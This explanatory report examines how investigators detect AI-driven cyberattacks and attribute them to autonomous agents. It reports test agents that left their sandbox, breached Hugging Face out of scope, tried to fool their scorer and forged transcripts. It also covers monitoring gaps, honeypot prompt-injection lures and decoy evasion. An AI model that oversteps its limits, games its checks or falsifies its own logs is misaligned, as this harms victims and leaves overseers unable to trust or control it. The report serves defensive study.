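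Other clues can further raise the probability that a model wrote the code, but the analyst can't treat them as independent. Long comments, help menus and neat formatting tend to appear together whether the author is a model or a person who likes to write tutorials, so counting each one separately would overstate the evidence.

### Why authorship doesn't show autonomy

An invented score looks the same whether a person pasted the code from a chat or an agent wrote and ran it. To see what this means for the calculation, suppose that agents produced a fifth of the AI-written exploits and that people pasted the rest:

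| Who produced the exploit | All exploits | Exploits with an invented score | Share of those with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acting alone | 200 | 20 | 19% |
| A person pasting a model's code | 800 | 80 | 76% |
| A person working without AI | 1,000 | 5 | 5% |

The score raises the chance that an agent was responsible from 10 to 19 percent, but only because it makes unaided human work unlikely. Agents account for one in five of the AI-written exploits with or without the score. The score therefore doesn't help distinguish an agent from a person who pasted AI-written code, and neither do the invented account numbers in the AWS intrusion.

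The software around a model can help show whether an attacker used an agent. Help Net Security's summary of Google's September 2026 report describes an exposed server that ran a framework called "Recon". It held instruction files for agents, a folder for their memory, and a knowledge file. Soon after the discovery, the exposed folder became a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets. These files are much better evidence of an agent than tidy code comments, because someone who only pastes code from a chat doesn't need to write instructions for an agent. However, they only describe what the operator set up, so they don't show which steps the agent chose.

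Google's November 2026 report on exploit_agent has the same limitation. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attackers' automation extended to gaining access to organisations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person directing each step.

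The difference in wording matters because the server held other tools. Help Net Security lists separate scripts for guessing passwords, installing web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server) and removing web shells left by rival attackers. The stolen data on the server shows that the operator got into some systems, but the operator could have used these scripts to get some of it. Google's claim that the exploitation ran without a human may well be correct, but the data alone wouldn't prove it.

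Ready-made attack frameworks may be easier to recognise. Google found several groups using open-source tools that let AI agents test a network's security, including ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Google says these frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in their traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Recognising one gives investigators evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on anyone's writing style. However, legitimate security testers can use the same frameworks, and Google expects the attackers to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

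### When a sample is not a campaign

Finding malicious code doesn't show that anyone has used it. PromptLock first drew attention as ransomware but turned out to be a university prototype. Its reported capabilities were more ambitious than PROMPTSTEAL's. According to Cyber Security News, it could identify whether it was on a personal computer, a server or an industrial controller, and then select whether to steal the files or encrypt them.

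PromptLock's code gave little reason to doubt that it was a real weapon. According to SonicWall, PromptLock sends written prompts to gpt-oss:20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, which returns scripts for each stage of the attack. The program reaches the model through an interface compatible with Ollama, software that lets people run models on their own machines. The file doesn't show whether it came from a criminal, who might choose this setup to avoid a provider's monitoring, or a researcher, who might choose it because it is cheap and convenient.

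Other publications grouped PromptLock with malware that attackers had used. The Hacker News (2025) named it alongside LAMEHUG as an example of malware with a built-in language model. Both programs fit that description, but PromptLock is a laboratory prototype, while LAMEHUG is a Russian state group's espionage tool. Google's November 2025 table has a separate status column, which lists PromptLock as experimental and PROMPTSTEAL as "observed in operations".

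MalTerminal is another doubtful case. Cyber Security News contrasts it with PromptLock and writes that researchers found it "in the wild". The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone deployed it and says it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised testers. Both accounts can be right if "in the wild" means only that someone outside the research team had uploaded the file to VirusTotal.

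The number of samples can also be misleading. On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released official patches for two flaws. Hundreds of exploits for them then appeared online, but none worked. Google blames AI-generated code for the wider flood of such fakes. The security community still had to spend time checking each one. A count of AI-written exploits from that week would have looked like a sudden wave of attacks.

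To show that a campaign took place, an investigator needs evidence besides the captured file, such as an infected machine, stolen data or a server the attackers used.

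## Intrusions by AI companies' own agents in 2026

Captured code and open servers show only part of an operation, so investigators have to infer the rest. They had less to infer in several 2026 intrusions because an AI developer or a government institute was running the agents responsible. The organisation running the agents can hold their instructions, reasoning and commands. If the victim also publishes what its own systems recorded, outsiders can check its conclusions against those records and see how long each side took to notice the intrusion.

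The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account of what the agents did and why. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted copies of the same investigation.

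Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They examined events only up to 13 July, so OpenAI is the main source on how it eventually recognised its own agents.

### From a hacking test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. They reached the internet because a shared internal service gave them an indirect route around OpenAI's isolation controls.

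Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on the shared service.

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack picked up, more than 90 percent joined in.

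The attack began on Saturday, 11 July. At 04:38 UTC, a malicious dataset uploaded by an agent made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets. By 16:07, agents could run their own commands there, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They then took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that they accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym.

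The evidence of autonomy is stronger here than in any of the hostile campaigns, because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the test's instructions limited agents to the flaw they had been given. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The agents also took assignments from each other. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and others coordinated the break-in by dividing it into specialised jobs.

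The records also give more evidence of the agents' motives than a victim could get from the stolen test data. OpenAI describes agents looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them were more interested in how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour judged that about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent in task solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues had little time to check this analysis and say that the two motives were often hard to separate.

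### What Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure doesn't identify those signals or state when the first one appeared.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion no later than Monday, 13 July, at most about 67 hours after the server first disclosed secrets. Wijk and colleagues report that the company locked the agents out that day, and on Thursday, 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It may have had signals on Saturday that nobody acted on. Hugging Face's list of improvements includes a system that alerts a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had been a weak spot.

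Most of the attack was over by Monday, 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts from Hugging Face's later, more detailed account, totalling about 17,600 recorded actions. Of these, 1,130, or 6 percent, took place that Monday. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on Sunday. Wijk and colleagues think some external process ended those runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face removed the remaining intruders, but it can't be credited with the earlier drop in activity.

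Some of the agents didn't realise that they had been caught. When their access stopped working, one guessed that a token had expired and another that the service was overloaded, so both decided to wait. Earlier, on 10 July, Hugging Face had rejected some agents as bots when they tried to create accounts or get access to data, but it hadn't recognised an intrusion. In the same period, other agents asked for access to restricted datasets and a few received it. Public websites routinely reject accounts, and nothing in the published reports suggests that these rejections led to the discovery of the intrusion.

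Hugging Face's conclusions about the attacker hold up well against the developer's records:

| Question | Hugging Face on 16 July | Developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI carry out the attack? | Yes, from end to end | Yes |
| Which model? | Unknown, either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one | An internal OpenAI model for about 95 percent of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5 percent |
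| Did a person direct it? | No, an autonomous agent framework ran it | No, agents chose the target and assigned each other work |
| How many agents? | A "swarm", with no count | About 700 |
| What were the agents built for? | Apparently security research | A test of hacking ability |

Hugging Face probably had more than its own logs, so this may not show that a victim's own logs are enough to establish autonomy. noze counts 3,779 actions on 9 July, two days before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face's servers, and associates them with escaping a sandbox and setting up remote control. It counts only about 12,700 actions from 11 to 13 July, but Hugging Face was already analysing more than 17,000 recorded events when it published its disclosure. If both figures count the same kind of event, the company must by then have had records from outside its production network.

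A likely source of evidence is a Modal customer's application that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Modal is a cloud computing company. The application's records would resemble the contents of the open servers that exposed other attackers. They could explain how Hugging Face described the agents' software so accurately, but they wouldn't explain the first alarm.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This delayed the analysis but not the detection of the attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. The company says this let it do in hours what would usually take days.

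### Why OpenAI recognised its agents later

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a shared service to communicate and reach other systems. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

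On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to that service that it failed. An alert the next day led responders to evidence that somebody had gained administrator rights to it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The difference matters because some alarms worked. Staff running a hacking test expect scans and exploits, so the June alert may have looked less serious to them than it would have elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason, but it says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or its significance at the time.

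OpenAI's timeline lists no alarm from the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were the attackers when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It had read about the breach and, as a customer, wanted to find out whether the attack had affected its data.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned unusual identity-related requests on OpenAI's own systems. Agents in later test runs were attacking those systems, and OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. A separate attack therefore triggered OpenAI's alert, six days after the first attack had ended. Without that later attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

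At 14:43, after this alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI's responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. It might eventually have identified OpenAI from the server name alone, but on 16 July it still listed the model as unknown.

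Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI publicly identified itself on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI could have noticed sooner if it had been reading what the agents wrote. It had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal programming work and paid less attention to research runs. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that the test could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

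That claim is plausible, since the agents openly discussed cheating and breaking into Hugging Face. But it was made with hindsight, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives no false alarm rate. The rate could be high when every agent in a test is trying to hack something. The June alert also shows that detection alone would not have been enough. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter as much as the monitor.

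Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for attempts by the agents to warn a person about the hacking and found none. One agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, but it didn't report the others. Another proposed on the board that it email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, but a third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The email might have drawn a human's attention to the operation, so this ethical objection may have helped the agents stay unnoticed.

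### Agents that weren't hiding from defenders

The case is weaker evidence of how long a hostile operator would have gone unnoticed, because a spy or extortionist usually tries to show defenders as little as possible. These agents were pursuing a good score and gave the most weight to what the scorer might see. An intruder trying to stay hidden would have had good reason to avoid two of their methods. They exchanged commands with Hugging Face's compromised machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, checking for new instructions every five seconds. Some also put stolen data in public repositories.

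In Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, says that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An intruder that avoids damage could also be harder to notice, because nothing stops working. A few actions looked more like concealment. One agent encrypted a private archive and split it into parts before uploading it, and noze lists cleanup among the activities of 13 July. The published accounts don't establish whether the agents did these things to avoid detection.

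The agents did try to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. They worked on ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and every reason the agents gave concerned the scorer rather than people. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed more skilful forgeries.

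OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts, unless the monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received. An agent that can alter the software recording its actions can weaken the best evidence of its autonomy, so a provider should keep a copy of the record where the agent can't reach it.

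Most transcripts of the agents' activity were incomplete, partly because the agents' workspaces had been reset, and none gave the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated those times and think they had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. Because many transcripts were very long, the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they caught these agents making mistakes. They also couldn't rule out that the model had misled them about an attack that other copies of it took part in.

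The case also can't show how quickly OpenAI would notice a paying customer running the same attack, because its customer services have filters and other safeguards that were missing from the test. OpenAI says the filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work, and that another model that reviews risky actions would have caught most of the dangerous ones in the runs it checked. Those are laboratory results on known examples, and a hostile customer could adapt to the filters.

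### Four different delays

The other incidents of 2026 are harder to compare, because the same dates aren't available for each. In one, an AI company's agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, on 18 June. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on when in August the company found out, detection took 44 to 74 days, and telling the government took another 10 to 40.

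Anthropic's agents breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, at least 13 weeks after the earliest evaluations. That interval can't be treated as the time Anthropic took to notice the breaches, because it includes any time spent investigating them before publication.

AISI ran agents on the live internet from 25 to 28 July. In these runs, a human maintainer, who decides which changes a software project accepts, rejected malicious code. The rejection is evidence that human review can stop an agent, but weaker evidence that the reviewer recognised one, because a maintainer can reject code as unsafe without knowing that an AI wrote it or that it is part of a larger attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described the incidents involving AISI and the security company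 Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

The table lists the dates separately. The Hugging Face breach has two rows because the victim and the developer discovered it separately. All dates are in 2026, and a dash means there is no firm date.

| Case | Act | Detection | Victim told | Publication | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, victim's side | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Not needed | 16 July | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted monitoring |
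| Hugging Face, developer's side | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI, after an alert about another attack |
| Modal customer's application | From 9 July | By 13 July | – | By 26 August | Hugging Face, which contacted Modal |
| OpenAI's internal software service | From 26 June | Alert on 27 June, administrator access found on 5 July | Not needed | August | OpenAI's monitoring and responders |
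| OpenAI's systems, later test runs | 19 July | 19 July | Not needed | August | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – | Not established |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's evaluations | From April | – | – | 30 July | Not established |
| AISI's live-internet runs | 25–28 July | – | – | – | A maintainer rejected the code |

OpenAI recognised its own agents as the intruders nine days after the Hugging Face breach began. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. In the Medicare case, detection and notification both took much longer. A single figure for time to disclosure would not separate these two delays, and it would make a company that investigates before publishing look slow to detect.

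Agents were running commands in the Modal customer's application by 9 July and used it as a base for attacking someone else. They lost access on 13 July, only after Hugging Face, which had better monitoring than the customer, found them and contacted Modal. The published accounts don't mention the customer noticing anything.

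## What controlled tests show about noticing AI attackers

The field cases include only intruders whom somebody caught. Controlled tests can also show how often defenders miss an intruder, if the researchers know who attacked and when. Researchers have mostly tested AI attackers either with decoys, which record anyone who connects, or on private networks where they launch the attack themselves. A decoy on the open internet can't show how often AI attackers are missed, because nobody knows how many AI visitors it failed to recognise.

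### Decoys that speak to language models

A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts and records attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to one, so the researcher only has to work out what kind of intruder each visitor is. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot that Reworr and Volkov built at Palisade Research, an AI safety research group, to identify visitors driven by a language model.

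The decoy accepted connections over SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine and type commands. Reworr and Volkov planted prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to change what a language model does, in the login banner, some files and the output of common commands. One message was an instruction to run a meaningless command before continuing with the task. Another described a command that worked only with the name of the first US president. An attack script doesn't act on such messages because it follows a fixed list of steps. If a visitor complied, the decoy displayed a request for something more revealing, such as a poem about the visitor's original purpose.

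A curious person might comply too, so the decoy also measured how quickly the visitor replied. In trials with agents that Reworr and Volkov built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read a message and type a reply. Most ordinary bots were just as fast as the agents, so speed alone couldn't identify a model. The two tests had to be combined:

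| Visitor | Obeys the planted text | Replies within about 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack script | No | Usually |
| Person | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Agent driven by a model | Often | Usually |

Reworr and Volkov ran the decoy at ten internet addresses, gave it domain names that sounded sensitive, and got it listed on search engines popular with hackers. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which 8 came from potential AI agents, meaning visitors that had obeyed the planted text. One had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who went along with the planted text.

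*Hunting for AI Hackers*, an early post about the project, reported one confirmed agent, which had passed both tests, among 7.6 million interactions. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 may be an overcount, because the dashboard counts attempts and the 14 attempts came from only seven addresses. Two of those addresses, which were close neighbours, together made six of the attempts.

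The first 8.1 million interactions produced 8 potential agents, and the next 8.5 million produced 6 more, so the rate didn't rise during 2025, the year of GTG-2002 and GTG-1002. This is only weak evidence that AI attacks were rare, because the decoy could recognise only models that obeyed the planted text, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such text. The speed test is also less reliable now, since a newer model that reasons at length before acting could respond as slowly as a human. Reworr and Volkov also acknowledge that a public SSH decoy attracts attackers who try every server they find, not those who have chosen a target. GTG-1002 chose its targets, so it would have had no reason to connect to the decoy.

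### Making the visitor identify itself

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of obedience with a decoy that withholds something the attacker wants. In one version, the decoy is an MCP server that appears to hold keys for deploying software. To get them, the visitor has to name the model it runs on, write a short record of the change it claims to be making, and wait while the server holds a request open.

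The name may be false, but models tend to word and organise the written record differently. The length of the wait shows the scaffold's time limit for a command. Other checks show whether the scaffold runs several tools at once and whether it masks passwords before the model reads them. If the visitor later tries to log in with the masked version of a password, the scaffold is masking them.

Pasquini and colleagues measure how well a request separates one attacker from another with a quantity between 0 and 1. For two models A and B, it is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the difference in how often they give each one:

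distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer from A) − P(answer from B)|

The overall score for a request is the average distance across all pairs of models. Suppose model A enters the username "admin" in a login form 60 percent of the time and "root" 40 percent, while model B enters each half the time. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A defender choosing between two equally likely models will be right at most (1 + distance) / 2 of the time, which here is 55 percent. A request for a paragraph of text might have a distance of 0.9, which would raise that limit to 95 percent.

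The method identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 percent of runs on two such decoys, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. It also identified the right scaffold out of four in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues cite, identified the model family in 98 percent of sessions from shell commands alone, but that test covered a single scenario and one model from each of seven families.

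These figures cover less than a defender usually needs to know. The classifier compares a visitor's writing with samples from known models and returns the closest match, so it would also name a known model if the visitor were an unfamiliar model or a person. A person who pasted in text from a chatbot could be identified as that chatbot. The writing is therefore evidence of AI use but weak evidence of autonomy. The scaffold checks are somewhat better evidence of autonomy, because a person copying text from a chat window has no tool time limit for the checks to detect.

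Picking AI agents out of all traffic is harder because they are so rare. Palisade confirmed three agents among 16.6 million interactions. A detector that recognised every AI agent and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 other interactions would raise about 16,600 false alarms while finding those three. A defender could use such a detector to sort visitors already under suspicion, but not to search everyday traffic.

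Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which Rouxii, an AI penetration tester, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19 percent when they did not. The most careful attackers may therefore be missing from honeypot data, as they are from the field cases.

### Tripwires in a cloud account

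A company can also place decoys inside its real systems. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), by Tracebit, which sells this kind of defence, covers 773 test runs in an AWS environment with deliberate weaknesses. The attacking agents, built on seven models, started with limited permissions and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

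All the runs included canaries, which are decoy resources that alert the owner when someone touches them. In some runs, Tracebit added up to nine kinds of trap meant to waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets. The agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with canaries alone, and in 13 of 70 runs with canaries and all nine kinds of trap.

Eight of those 13 successes came from ten runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The traps still slowed Astra, lengthening its average run from 9 minutes to 81. Four of the other models never reached an objective against the full set of traps. On its own, a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys cut those four models' success from 39 of 40 runs to 2 of 40.

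These results are about hindering an attacker and include no detection times. Tracebit says one of its earlier benchmarks showed that canaries can warn a defender before an AI attacker's first critical action. A sales diagram on the same page labels the 70 successful baseline runs "No alert", which is hard to reconcile with an environment that had canaries.

The test gives a rough idea of how quickly a defender would have to act. In 41 of the 71 baseline runs, the agents reached an objective within five minutes. An alert in the first minute would have left four minutes to read it, believe it and shut off access. For comparison, the intruder in the November AWS case took eight minutes to gain administrator rights. With all the traps in place, no agent reached an objective within five minutes, so the traps may help a team with working alarms mainly by giving it more time.

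### "The Last Ones"

On a cyber range, researchers choose the attacker and can record everything it does. The best-known results come from "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

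A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the size of the improvement well. If the two Mythos checkpoints' nine successes were spread at random over their 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18 percent of the time. Some improvement is likely, though, because the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

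AISI says the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. Its May post described the networks as small and undefended and noted that the attacker starts with access. After the April test, AISI concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

A completed run is therefore evidence of capability and of autonomy, in the sense that the model can get through a long attack and recover from mistakes without step-by-step direction. It doesn't show whether a defender would have noticed the attack, since the model had no reason to avoid detection and may have been much noisier than necessary.

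A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it, even if each chance is small. Suppose every step had a 5 percent chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, independently of the others. An attacker would then have a 0.95³², or about 19 percent, chance of finishing all 32 steps unnoticed. At 10 percent per step, that would fall to about 3 percent. In practice, the chance of detection varies by step, and the steps aren't independent. A scan of the whole network is much easier to detect than reading a file, and a team that has missed ten alerts may well miss the eleventh. Still, a model that finishes an unmonitored range in 6 of 10 attempts could finish a monitored one far less often, depending on the chances of detection and response, which AISI's test was not designed to measure.

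AISI said in both posts that it planned to add active defences, but there was still nobody watching the hardened range that two later models broke into.

### Ranges with an AI defender

Tests that put a defender on the network are much rarer than tests of whether an attack works. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and for CYBER RANGES, which supplied two of the networks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest that included a defender.

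When nobody defended two simpler networks, the attacker captured every flag (a marker that proves access to a machine) on the one with 6 machines and 20 of 30 flags on the one with 30. With a defender on every machine, or one defender controlling all of them, it captured none. On the larger network, the defenders achieved this by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, which has little to do with noticing an attacker. A real company couldn't block that much traffic for long, because its customers and staff need the servers.

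The two networks from CYBER RANGES were more complex and are more informative about detection. One imitated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider connected to a government agency. The defender got a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring system. Each row with a defender in this table is a single run:

| Network | Defender | First detection of the attacker | Machines compromised | Length |
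|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | – | 11 of 13 | 4 h 11 min |
| Technology company | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 | 12 h 9 min |
| Technology company | alias2-mini, a smaller model | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 | 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare and government | None | – | 16, including some beyond the 15 originally listed | About 48 h over several sessions |
| Healthcare and government | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
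| Healthcare and government | alias2-mini | None through monitoring of the attacked servers | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

In the best defence, the attacker's scanning and password guessing produced 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. The defender blocked the attacker's address on the firewalls and mail servers over the next 16 minutes. The attacker tried for about six more hours to get around the block but failed.

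On the technology company's network, the defender that noticed the attacker sooner did worse. The smaller model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes but left the monitoring system's default passwords in place, and later locked itself out of its machine. Opus 4.6 took two hours, so the smaller model was about six times faster, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say ten. Opus 4.6 changed the staff passwords, which slowed the attacker down, but it also left the monitoring system's passwords unchanged. The attacker logged in there and read the new staff passwords in the records of Opus 4.6's commands.

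The last row of the table shows that a failed attack doesn't mean the defender detected it. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still made no progress, mainly because the servers already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Scoring only the outcome would have rated both defenders equally, and scoring only time to detection would have ranked the losing defender higher on the other network.

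Each pairing had only one run, so none of these times is a reliable estimate. An AI defender that knows an attack is likely and has no other work is also a poor proxy for a tired analyst working a weekend shift.

### An automated attacker against a commercial product

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran 20 attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, which many companies use to detect and block suspicious behaviour on their computers. The attacker was NodeZero, an autonomous penetration-testing tool that their employer, Horizon3.ai, sells. They don't describe NodeZero as driven by a language model, so the results are better evidence about automated attacks in general than about AI agents.

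In the tabulated tests, Defender detected between 86 and 100 percent of events and prevented between 0 and 15 percent. These percentages don't measure the share of the attacker's steps that Defender noticed. A single test contains up to 4,260 events, while the attacker took only about 2,388 actions in all 20 tests. The event total must therefore include records that Defender itself produced, and those would count as detected almost automatically.

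The study is more useful for showing how alarms can mislead. One Defender rule, meant to stop the theft of passwords from Windows' memory, fired 55 times while the attacker made 370 attempts at such theft. Prinos and Brush found that most of the programs that set it off were ordinary Windows processes, so the apparent detection rate of 15 percent is misleading. The rule never logged a block within a minute of a matching attack. But Defender reports this kind of event only once an hour for each process, so some real blocks may be missing from the log.

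Defender's behaviour also changed during the study. On 18 May, its automated response system logged 111 blocking actions against an attack on the unprotected baseline, and two days later, with the same settings, it logged 991. In early trials it had shut down the attacker so thoroughly that several tests in a row produced almost no data, apparently because alerts from previous runs had raised its estimate of the danger. The researchers began clearing its alerts between tests, which made the experiment workable but removed the record of earlier attacks that a real defender would have.

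A detection in a log still has to reach a person or program that acts on it. Defender produced about 207,000 alerts over the 20 tests, or roughly 10,000 per test. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01 percent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

### Whether AI attackers are noisier than people

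In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, the security company Sophos claims that defenders can detect human and AI intruders by the same signals, and that only the attack's speed differs. It describes one AI attack as loud and says existing detections caught it. Sophos's claim fits the field cases, where network logs rarely showed anything specific to AI, but it is a vendor's judgement rather than a measured result.

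Alert counts from the ranges can't show whether models make noisier choices than people do, because the counts mostly reflect which tools the attacker used. In the healthcare and government test, the attacker used standard scanning and password-guessing programs, and the test recorded 4,157 alerts, or about 130 a minute. A person typing commands by hand would cause far fewer, but a person running the same programs would set off much the same alerts. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give both the same target and tools, tell both to avoid notice, and compare the logs.

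Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a comparison of skill on a university network of 8,000 machines, where ARTEMIS, a group of AI agents, outperformed nine of ten human testers. That ranking doesn't measure how easy each was to notice. An agent could outperform a person by trying more things, which would probably make it easier to notice, or by choosing better targets, which could make it harder to notice.

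## How a laboratory could score stealth

In December 2026, just after two OpenAI models solved a hardened range called Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). No such team was watching the range. To get that evidence, a laboratory has to run the attack against a defender and record what the defender noticed, when, and whether the response worked.

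### What a test can record

The clues from the field cases translate into six measurements:

| Measurement | How to record it | Clue from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per completed step | Distinct alerts divided by the attack steps the agent finished | Scans and failed logins in victims' logs |
| Time to first alert | From the agent's first contact with the network | Hugging Face's delay of up to 67 hours |
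| Time to an effective response | Until the agent stops making progress | The AWS intruder's 103 minutes with administrator rights |
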